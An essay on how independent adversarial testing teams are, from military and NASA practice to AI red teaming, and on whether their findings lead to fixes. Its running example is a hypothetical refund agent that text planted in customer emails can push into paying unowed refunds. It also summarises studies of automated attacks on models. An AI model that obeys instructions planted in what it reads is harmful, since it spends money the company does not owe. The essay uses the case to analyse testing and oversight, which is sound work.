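# Independence of adversarial testing teams and how their findings lead to corrective action

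## Adversarial testing and why it matters who carries it out

Adversarial testing is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or to misuse it, with the owner's permission, so that its weaknesses can be found and fixed. It is more commonly called red teaming, and the people who do it are a red team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Companies hire red teams to break into their own networks, armed forces use them to play the enemy, and AI developers use them to learn what a hostile user could get a model to do. AI models are also commonly tested with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, whereas a red team can change its approach as it learns how a system behaves.

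A red team usually works for, or under contract to, the organisation whose work it attacks, and this causes much of the difficulty with the practice.

### From war games to AI models

The name "red team" dates from US military exercises of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Defenders are still called the "blue team". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran such simulations for the armed forces. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours further back, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812.

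*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (Defense Science Board, 2003) uses "red team" broadly, for any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, including devil's advocates and panels of independent advisers. The Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Department of Defense's record with red teams to be mixed at best. One of its examples was Millennium Challenge 2002, which Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history. The red team there learned that the organisers had scripted the results so that the US side would win. Another example was a missile defence programme that asked small groups of young officers and civilian engineers, who were given no classified information, to devise ways of defeating US defence systems. They often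 built working devices from commercial parts, and several of these performed in flight tests. Even so, the Board could not tell whether the programme had had much effect on missile defence.

The Board rated more highly a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in the missile submarine fleet since the early 1970s. The programme's members were free to criticise, and they reported to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and had the power to order corrective action.

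Computer security took up adversarial testing in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, which created the risk that one user's program would read another's data. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how RAND staff tried to get round the security controls of early time-sharing systems for the government. In 1972 a US Air Force panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported that "tiger teams", as such testers were then called, had succeeded every time they tried to defeat the controls of an existing system. The panel doubted that patching the holes one by one would ever work, and proposed instead to build systems around a small core of code that would handle all the security functions.

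The AI field adopted red teaming late. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

### How testing a model differs from testing a network

In ordinary software, a vulnerability usually comes from an isolated mistake, such as a missing check on user input or an incorrect file permission. Once the tester has shown the problem, a programmer can often remove it with a small code change, and the tester can repeat the attack to confirm that it no longer works. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of software security testing, but they also explain why this routine does not fully apply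 to AI systems.

An AI model's output can vary from one run to the next, even when the input is the same, so an attack often works only some of the time. Suppose an attack works on two attempts in a hundred. If a tester repeats it twenty times after a repair and the attack never succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the repair worked. Even if the repair did nothing, twenty clean runs would occur about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.67, if the runs are independent). It takes about 150 clean runs to bring that chance below one in twenty. If the weakness remains, an attacker who can send a thousand messages can expect about twenty successes.

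AI models are also harder to repair. A model's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical values set during training, so there is seldom a faulty line of code to edit. Developers often cannot explain why a failure occurred. They may have to train the model further, which takes time and can alter its behaviour elsewhere, or build protections around it, such as filters or limits on what it can do. According to Sinha and colleagues, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied one of them, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress.

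The difference between models and networks is one of degree. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch either, so the industry blocks known attacks and makes new ones harder. Most AI products also contain a lot of ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is easiest to break. Still, a flaw in a model tends to be harder to remove than a flaw in a network, and easier to dispute. A product manager can call a failure seen twice in a hundred tries a fluke, and the tester can't point to a line of code that causes it.

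### A refund agent two weeks from release

In a hypothetical case, a retailer plans to release an AI agent, a system that can act as well as produce text, in two weeks. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds without a human clerk. The company's red team finds that text planted in a customer's email can trigger payments the company does not owe. This is a familiar type of flaw called prompt injection, in which a model treats material it should only read as instructions.

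The retailer here is the *developer*, the organisation or team that builds the system under test and gains from its release. A *finding* is a weakness that the red team has recorded together with the evidence and a rating of its severity. A log showing how many of the test emails produced a payment, and for what sums, would count, but a casual remark that the agent seems easy to fool would not.

Because the testers are the retailer's own employees, this is *first-party testing*. If the retailer had paid a security firm to do the work, it would be *second-party testing*. *Third-party testing* is done by a body with no such tie to the developer, such as a public institute. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, says that large third-party programmes have broad support but that few people have tried to run one. These labels are only a rough guide to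 independence, which also depends on factors such as who controls the budget and who decides what to test.

A *correction* removes a particular fault, while *corrective action* removes its cause so that the fault does not recur. If the engineers block every email that contains the wording the red team used, they have made a correction, and a slightly different wording may well bring the fault back. Corrective action here might mean holding every refund until a separate program has matched it against the order record, whatever the email says. It might also mean finding out why the design let the contents of an email authorise a payment. The Anderson panel relied on much the same distinction when it argued against patching half a century earlier. Other companies may also fail to adopt a fix. Sinha and colleagues cite a weakness that let outsiders extract training data from a model. OpenAI patched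 it after researchers disclosed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

With two weeks to go, the questions in the retailer's case are whether the red team will find the flaw and report it candidly, and whether anyone will fix it.

Adversarial testing can fail because the test or its results are skewed, or because nobody acts on the findings. A red team leader whose bonus depends on the launch date may rate a flaw as minor, or a product manager may leave payments out of the test. In either case, the company's engineers never get the chance to act. The team may also report a serious flaw accurately, but to a manager who has no engineers to spare before the launch. Hiring an outside tester might help with the first problem but not the second, since an outsider normally has no power to change or delay the product. In its review of a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025),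 a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that red teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. Majumdar and colleagues call a red-teaming exercise "performative" unless the organisation tracks the problems, repairs them and checks the repairs.

Making a testing team more independent can make its findings less likely to lead to corrective action, and vice versa. The Defense Science Board's list of typical causes of failure includes a team losing its independence and being "captured" by the bureaucracy, and a team being so far from the decisions that nobody needs to listen to it. Moving the testers away from the developers guards against capture but increases the risk of irrelevance. The Board therefore described the task as managing a trade-off between independence and interaction.

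Some real testers have described situations close to the retailer's. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after the software existed, and four described testing just before public release, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into the systems behind a weather prediction product. The defenders had no way to close the hole, and the leadership ordered the attacks to stop. These interviews show that such pressure occurs but not how common it is, because the sample is small, the researchers found part of it through personal referrals, and the stories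 come from only one side.

### A loosely defined practice

People in the field do not agree on what "red teaming" covers, so a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model is less informative than it seems. Participants in the CSET workshop acknowledged that no best practices existed. They generally accepted that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute even that. People often use the term interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do.

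Testers' training and employers both shape what they mean by red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts for language models. Twenty saw the work as a search through an enormous space of possible inputs, in which success means finding many different failures. The other two, who came from natural language processing, saw it as detecting content already defined as harmful. Most of the 22 were doctoral students, so the split may look different inside companies. Ren and colleagues found a comparable divide in China, where testers at outsourcing firms spoke of imitating hackers, while employees of technology companies spoke of evaluating how systems and users respond. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success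 rates, identifies automation as one source of the confusion over the term, because it blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarks.

Even two teams that agree on what adversarial testing means may do very different things. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions. Some were a single line and others several hundred words, and some never stated what would count as harm. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attempts against five models. Instructions that named the risk either very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including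 examples of harm led to more successful attacks, while including explicit definitions of harm led to fewer.

The last two results rest on differences among only five original texts, and the attackers were AI agents, so the effects may differ in size for human teams. It still seems safe to conclude that whoever writes the instructions strongly influences what the test can find. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that results published without the instructions cannot be interpreted.

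Because red teaming is loosely defined, a developer that tests its own product chooses what the term means, along with the instructions, the testers and the stopping point. It also gains from a reassuring result, which raises doubts about self-testing. A clean result cannot be a guarantee, though outsiders tend to read it as one. Bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an early survey of the field, Feffer and Sinha (2024) concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft staff, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current AI red teaming works and offer their own experience as a partial answer.

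Companies may still be using red teaming effectively in private, as Feffer and Sinha acknowledge. CSET grants that companies have understandable reasons to keep the details private, including the risk of helping attackers. But outsiders cannot tell good testing from bad. Suppose the retailer had told its red team to look for rude or offensive replies. The testers could have worked honestly for two weeks, found several, and seen the engineers fix them, without ever sending the agent an email with planted text. The company could then truthfully say that it had red-teamed the refund agent before release, and its customers could not know that nobody had tested the payments.

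## Kinds and degrees of independence

A tester can be independent of a developer in one respect and dependent in another. For instance, the retailer's red team might have its own manager, while the refund agent's product manager controls the team's budget. Engineers who check safety-critical software dealt with such cases decades before AI developers did, and they divided independence into parts that they could judge separately.

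### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The best-known division of independence into kinds comes from IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Verification checks whether a product matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. When an organisation separate from the developer does this work, engineers call it independent verification and validation, or IV&V. IV&V overlaps with red teaming but is broader, because much of it consists of reviewing requirements, designs and code. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), analysts ask whether software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. Red teams mostly work on the last two questions.

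IEEE (2005) defines independence by three parameters in a non-binding annex to the 2004 edition of the standard. NASA's 2022 standard on software assurance uses the same definition. A newer edition of the IEEE standard also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025).

*Technical independence* means that the testers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem and the solution. People who are too close to a design tend to overlook its subtler errors. Testers should also have their own tools, though they may share expensive ones, such as a simulator, if they first check that the shared tool does not hide errors. Suppose the retailer's engineers built a simulated inbox that strips hidden text from emails before the refund agent reads them. A red team that borrowed this inbox would miss any attack that relied on hidden text, however honest and skilled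 its members were.

A second check adds most when it misses different flaws from the first. If the developers' tests and the red team each miss one flaw in five, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in twenty-five. If the red team shares all the developers' assumptions, it misses the same flaws, and together they still miss one in five. Most real teams fall somewhere between these two cases.

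*Managerial independence* means that an organisation outside both the development group and the management of the programme is responsible for the testing. The testers choose which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without asking the developers for approval. A developer who saw the findings first could bargain over the wording or the severity rating before anyone else knew about them.

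*Financial independence* means that someone outside the development organisation controls the testing budget. Otherwise, when a project runs late, the development organisation can spend the testing money on more programming, which ends the tests early without anyone having to forbid them.

### From a separate organisation to an embedded team

Few testing teams meet all three conditions in full. IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates how much independence each provides.

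| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the company running the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
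| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Each step away from the classical form buys something. Integrated testers give up some of their fresh viewpoint so that developers hear about problems sooner. Internal testers already know the system, but the development group controls their budget, and pressure from colleagues can make them less aggressive. Embedded testers mainly check that the developers follow their own procedures, and nobody asks them to run independent tests. (AI evaluators use the same word very differently: in an *embedded assessment*, outsiders get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's.)

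The appropriate form of independence depends on the possible consequences of an error. IEEE sorts software into four integrity levels by how severe those consequences would be and how likely the conditions that would produce them are. Regulations and industry standards generally require the classical form at the highest level, where an error could cause deaths, the loss of a mission or very large financial losses. IEEE considers the modified form appropriate one level down.

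IEEE gives the modified form its highest rating for financial independence because the project sets aside a separate budget for the testers. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes the same form less favourably, because the testers take both their direction and their funding from the organisation that directs the developers. A separate budget protects testers only if the people who want the money for development cannot move it. Anyone judging such a team therefore needs to know who can cut its budget halfway through a project, which cannot be inferred from the label "modified".

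US Air Force representatives told the Council's committee that the further IV&V teams were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. They also believed that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful. These were impressions, and the committee measured neither effect, but the first fits the trade-off between independence and interaction that the Defense Science Board described.

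### NASA's programme for checking software

In the Space Shuttle programme of the early 1990s, NASA had several groups checking flight software, each independent in a different way. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director rather than the Shuttle programme. But the programme partly funded its checks, so it lacked financial independence. At IBM, one of the companies writing the software, the checking team and the programmers reported to different parts of the company. Two outside contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the development contractors. One of them, Intermetrics, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It looked at other parts only occasionally, after the programme had identified them as pressing, although by IEEE's definition the testers should have made that choice.

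The National Research Council contrasted this with the Navy's Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it.

NASA now has a dedicated IV&V Program, which it funds and manages separately from the projects the program examines. According to NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page from an older edition of its engineering handbook, IV&V is required for all human space flight, projects costing more than $1 billion over their lifetime, projects with significant radioactive material, and some smaller but important missions. A project that wants an exemption has to request a waiver, which goes to an advisory board and then to the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance, who makes the final decision. NASA says this central control is meant to protect the work from pressures within a particular project.

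When the programme lacks the funds to cover a project that meets the criteria, NASA expects the project to pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. A project that pays is funding its own tester, which the separate budget was meant to prevent.

The analysts work fairly closely with the developers from day to day. NASA tells them to coordinate their plans with the developer, encourage technical exchange and arrange access to the project's issue-tracking system. They give their most severe findings an extra internal review before submitting them, and they track every issue until the project, the IV&V team or both close it. They also recommend whether a project should move to its next stage, but the project's management decides. The programme thus has considerable independence but less authority, and the same distinction applies to an in-house red team's role in release decisions.

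Most of the evidence that this independence improves the software comes from NASA itself. NASA reports that new analysts with new tools found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Another NASA review found that teams on four recent spaceflight projects at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory perceived benefits beyond those of checks by their own staff. A fresh perspective plausibly helped, but neither account separates the effect of independence from that of additional people and better tools.

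### Scales used for safety systems and inspection bodies

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant when pressure rises too far. Its scale of independence is simpler than IEEE's and is based on how separate a system's safety assessor is from the people who built it. An *independent person* has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An *independent department* is separate from the departments that did the work. An *independent organisation* is separate in its management and other resources.

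How independent an assessor must be depends on the safety integrity level, a target from 1 to 4 for how reliably the safety function must work. For assessing a system's design, an independent person is enough at level 1, level 2 calls for an independent person or department, level 3 for a department or organisation, and level 4 for an organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the more independent option applies if the developer has little experience with similar designs, or if the design or technology is unusually complex or new. By this reasoning, a company releasing its first AI agent would need a more independent assessor than a company updating a familiar alarm system of similar importance.

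The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, classifies them by their ties to the items they inspect. A type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining such items. A type B body is a separate, identifiable part of a company that does some of these things, and inspects only for that company. A type C body also belongs to such a company, but need not be a separate part of it and may inspect for outside customers. It must still divide responsibilities so that the same person does not normally design and inspect the same item.

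In the retailer's case, a security firm with no stake in such agents could qualify as type A, and a separate testing department at the retailer as type B. A consultancy that built refund agents and also inspected them for other shops would be type C. Unlike IEC 61508, this standard does not match the type to the danger, so a regulator or customer has to decide which type is good enough for the purpose. All three types must be impartial, and none is by definition more skilled than another.

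Both scales are easy to apply because they rely on facts about organisations. They reveal less about the pressures on a particular tester.

### Five threats to a tester's judgement

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the profession's international code of ethics, lists five threats that can distort a person's judgement. All of them could arise in the test of the refund agent.

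A *self-interest* threat exists when the tester stands to gain or lose from the result. For example, the red team's leader might own shares whose value depends on a successful launch.

*Self-review* occurs when people evaluate their own earlier work, as when the engineer who wrote the agent's email filter joins the red team and has to attack that filter.

*Advocacy* means promoting the organisation's position so strongly that objectivity suffers. If the red team's leader has spent a month assuring banks that the agent is safe, a serious finding would contradict the leader's own public statements.

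*Familiarity* comes from a long or close relationship. After working with the payments engineers for three years, a tester may take their word that an email can't reach the refund controls and leave that route untested, even without pressure from anyone.

*Intimidation* covers real and perceived pressure. For example, a product manager might mention that the company will review the red team's headcount after launch. In the interviews by Ren and colleagues, a Chinese tester described similar pressure from a boss who hinted that the defenders should win.

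The code requires accountants to respond to a serious threat by removing its cause, applying a safeguard or declining the work. To guard against familiarity, a tester from another team could repeat part of the work. A tester who owns shares could sell them or stay out of the exercise.

IEEE's three conditions address only some of these threats. Technical independence reduces self-review, while managerial and financial independence make intimidation harder. But an outside firm can meet all three conditions and still become too friendly with the developer over the years, particularly because even classical IV&V normally involves a close working relationship. It can also start to act as the developer's advocate if its name appears in the marketing.

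### Independence in fact, in appearance, and competence

The accountants' code also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor with independence of mind, often called independence in fact, reaches conclusions without letting outside influences compromise professional judgement. An auditor with independence in appearance avoids circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's judgement was compromised.

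Independence of mind and independence in appearance can exist without each other. A tester with shares in the developer might report every flaw candidly, and an outsider with no financial ties might soften a report to avoid an awkward meeting. Readers of a report cannot inspect a tester's state of mind, so they have to rely mainly on appearances. This is why rules about shares, fees and reporting lines apply even to people of known integrity. The National Research Council points out that in embedded independent verification and validation (IV&V), any independence comes solely from the team's diligence and integrity. That may be enough for a colleague who knows the team well, but a customer cannot check it.

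Competence is separate from independence, because a tester with no ties to the developer may still fail to find a flaw. Suppose an expert insider finds 80% of the serious flaws in a product but, under pressure, reports only half of those at their true severity. An outsider who knows the product less well finds 40% and reports them all accurately. In both cases, decision-makers receive accurate reports of 40% of the serious flaws. The remedies differ, because the insider needs protection from the pressure and the outsider needs better access or training.

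In AI, it is often hard to find auditors who are both independent and expert. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of outside audits for developers of the most capable models in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They note that many experts on these models own shares in the companies that make them. Excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors, so they would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and ask other team members to disclose their holdings. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks but could not lead the audit.

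### Four hard cases

In one common structure, a red team reports to the head of research, whose staff also train the model. The red team may well have technical independence, if its members write their own tests and did not work on the model. It lacks managerial independence, because the same executive is responsible for both the model and the team that criticises it. Under a literal reading of IEC 61508, the red team might still count as an independent department if the organisation chart shows it separately. The same team has more independence when it tests the payment controls of a product that another division built, because the head of research is not responsible for those controls.

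A tester who helped design a safeguard is not technically independent when testing it, even if the tester and the design team report to different managers. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose standards govern auditors employed by the organisation they examine, presumes that people lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months. A waiting period weakens the designer's loyalty to the work, but the designer may still hold the mistaken assumption that made the safeguard vulnerable. Other testers could still use the designer's knowledge by planning their own attacks first, then asking how the safeguard works, and judging the severity of any failure themselves.

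A bonus tied to the launch date is harder to catch with IEEE's definition. Suppose the red team has a separate manager and a protected budget, but its members receive a bonus only if the refund agent launches on time. IEEE defines financial independence by who controls the budget for the work. It mentions adverse financial pressure but has no specific test for the testers' own pay. The accountants' code treats such a bonus as a clear self-interest threat, and ISO/IEC 17020 forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results. *Organisational independence* therefore has to mean separation in personal rewards as well as in reporting line, budget and choice of what to test. Paying testers for each finding instead would give them a reason to report many trivial flaws.

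The last case is a contractor with a single client. It has its own staff, managers and methods, as in classical IV&V, but losing that client would close the firm. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically treat income from one client as a threat to independence once it reaches 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earns $1.5 million a year, all from one developer, would need $8.5 million from other clients to bring that developer's share down to 15%.

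Brundage and colleagues concede that such limits may be too strict for AI, because very few companies develop the most capable models. They suggest that the threshold may need to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 includes a weaker safeguard, disclosure, which at least lets readers discount a report from a dependent firm. Dependence does not make the contractor's findings false. A critical report from a firm that risked its only contract is, if anything, easier to believe, while a favourable one needs more support.

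### Whether an in-house team can be independent

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone insufficient to give the public credible assurance, though they accept that a company's internal auditors may have some operational independence from its product teams. A developer has to judge whether its product is safe while also trying to release it quickly and gain customers. That conflict can lead managers to narrow the scope of a safety team's work or press it to approve a release early. People inside a close-knit company may also stop voicing doubts even without pressure from managers. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning and attribute them partly to excessive self-certification.

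They demand more independence when an audit is meant to give more confidence. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, auditors make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. The next level adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and requires audit firms to draw revenue from several sources. At the third level, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

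Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, an internal audit function can be independent even though it is part of the company. The head of internal audit must report directly to the board, which approves the function's mandate and budget and has a say in the head's appointment and removal. These rules are meant to keep managers from controlling the people who examine their work. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), which Brundage and colleagues cite, argues that AI companies should adopt this model.

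The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different audiences. A reporting line to the board helps directors who want to know whether managers are hiding a problem. It helps customers and the public much less, since the directors themselves may want the product released. The National Research Council made a similar point about internal IV&V in 1993, writing that true managerial and financial independence is lost "at least from the customer's perspective".

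Older engineering practice offers some support for in-house testing. IEC 61508 allows a company to use an internal group as its "independent organisation" if the group has the necessary skills and is separate from the developers in management and resources. NASA's IV&V Program is part of the same agency as many of the projects it examines, but it counts as independent because the standard requires separation only from the *development organisation*. Still, NASA as a whole wants its missions to fly, so this separation would do little to reassure someone who distrusted the entire agency.

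An outside firm that the developer can replace at will may be less free to criticise than an internal auditor whose job and budget the board protects. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients. Several of these researchers also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or could sell audits, so they have an interest in the demand for outside auditors. That is a reason to examine their argument closely, but the conflict of interest inside a developer is still real.

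Many in-house red teams would fail even the internal auditors' test, because a team that reports to a head of research, security or product is part of management and lacks the reporting line to the board that the standards approve. If the retailer moved its red team under the board's audit committee, the directors would have more reason to trust its report on the refund agent. A bank deciding whether to connect the agent to its payment system would still have good reason to ask for a tester the retailer does not employ.

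## Who chooses and pays the tester

If a bank asks the retailer for an outside test of the refund agent, the bank will probably receive a report from a firm that the retailer chose and paid. The firm may be honest and skilled, but it also wants the retailer to hire it again, and the retailer's managers want a report that lets them launch on time.

The argument that developers should not choose or pay their testers has three premises: testers respond to incentives, a client who picks and pays the tester biases the result, and separating client and tester reduces bias enough to outweigh the loss of knowledge about the system. Each premise faces a serious objection. Few people have studied how payment affects AI testing, so most of the evidence comes from pollution control, accounting and medicine. Brundage and colleagues found so little evidence on the alternatives to payment by the developer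 that they declined to recommend one.

### What a candid report costs the tester

Suppose a retailer pays a security firm $1 million for a test. The retailer is 80% likely to hire the firm again next year at the same fee if the report is mild, and 50% likely if it is harsh. The firm can then expect $800,000 in fees after a mild report and $500,000 after a harsh one, so candour costs it $300,000. The firm has this incentive to write a mild report even if nobody threatens it, as long as the retailer's managers prefer suppliers who cause them less trouble.

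A penalty for concealing flaws could offset this cost, but it must exceed the expected loss of income divided by the chance of discovery. If outsiders discover one concealment in ten, the penalty must exceed $3 million, three times the whole fee, to outweigh an expected loss of $300,000. If they discovered half of all concealments, a penalty just above $600,000 would be enough.

These figures cover a single renewal. If the same odds apply every year and a lost client never returns, a firm that always writes mild reports will get four more contracts on average. One harsh report followed by mild ones cuts that to two and a half. Candour then costs the firm $1.5 million in fees, and the penalty would have to exceed $15 million. The loss may be smaller, since fees are not profits and a firm that loses a client can give its staff other work. A reputation for candour may also attract customers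 who want a report that others will believe.

If someone other than the retailer assigns the tester, the tester's chance of another contract need not depend on the report. If that chance is 80% whether the tester discloses problems or conceals them, disclosure doesn't hurt its prospects, and even a small penalty for concealment makes disclosure the better choice.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

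The best evidence that testers respond to such changes comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants obtained their environmental audits. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured emissions on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

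Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

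The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the trial the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

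Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements by the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%.

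Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain that truthful findings led to repairs mainly where the owner expected serious consequences for doing nothing. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over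 the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change mattered, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the checks. The trial therefore gives only weak support to a central fund that never checks its testers' work.

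Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The research funder 3ie, which supported the trial, says the revised scheme also included a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The gains may not last, since auditors and checkers could start to collude over time.

Repeat checks are harder in red teaming. An engineering college can measure the same chimney with the same instruments ten days later, but a second red team that finds a new flaw has not shown that the first team hid it. An alternative is to plant known flaws in a test version of the product and see whether the testers report them. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Planting a flaw would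 test both competence and candour, but if a tester didn't report it, the client couldn't tell whether the tester had missed it or kept quiet.

### Bias that testers do not notice

The calculation above assumes that the tester knows about a flaw and decides whether to hide it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process it calls "moral seduction". If this is right, penalties will have limited effect, because they cannot deter people from something they do not know they are doing.

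In one of three experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The experiment involved no real money or client, and its consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

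Another experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the researchers and could earn $3 for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

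The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in the client's gains, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. In the last experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the bias appeared again whether or not the agents had got to know their clients.

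If people lean towards whoever they work for even on a fixed fee, changing the fee may achieve little. This is a strong objection to the premise that incentives drive testers' behaviour. However, the experiment on payment had only 56 agents across six groups and involved sums of a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. The task also differed from the one in Gujarat, where many auditors seem to have reported numbers that nobody had measured. Incentives may matter most when testers would have to lie deliberately, while loyalty to a client may have more influence when they are making honest but uncertain judgements.

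Both problems arise in red teaming. If a log shows that the refund agent made a payment it should not have made, there is little room for interpretation. But rating the flaw as moderate or severe requires guessing how many attackers would find it and how much they would steal, and a tester who works for the retailer may guess low in good faith. A fixed fee from the retailer would not remove this bias. It would probably help more to agree on the severity criteria before the test, or to have someone who does not work for the retailer assign the ratings.

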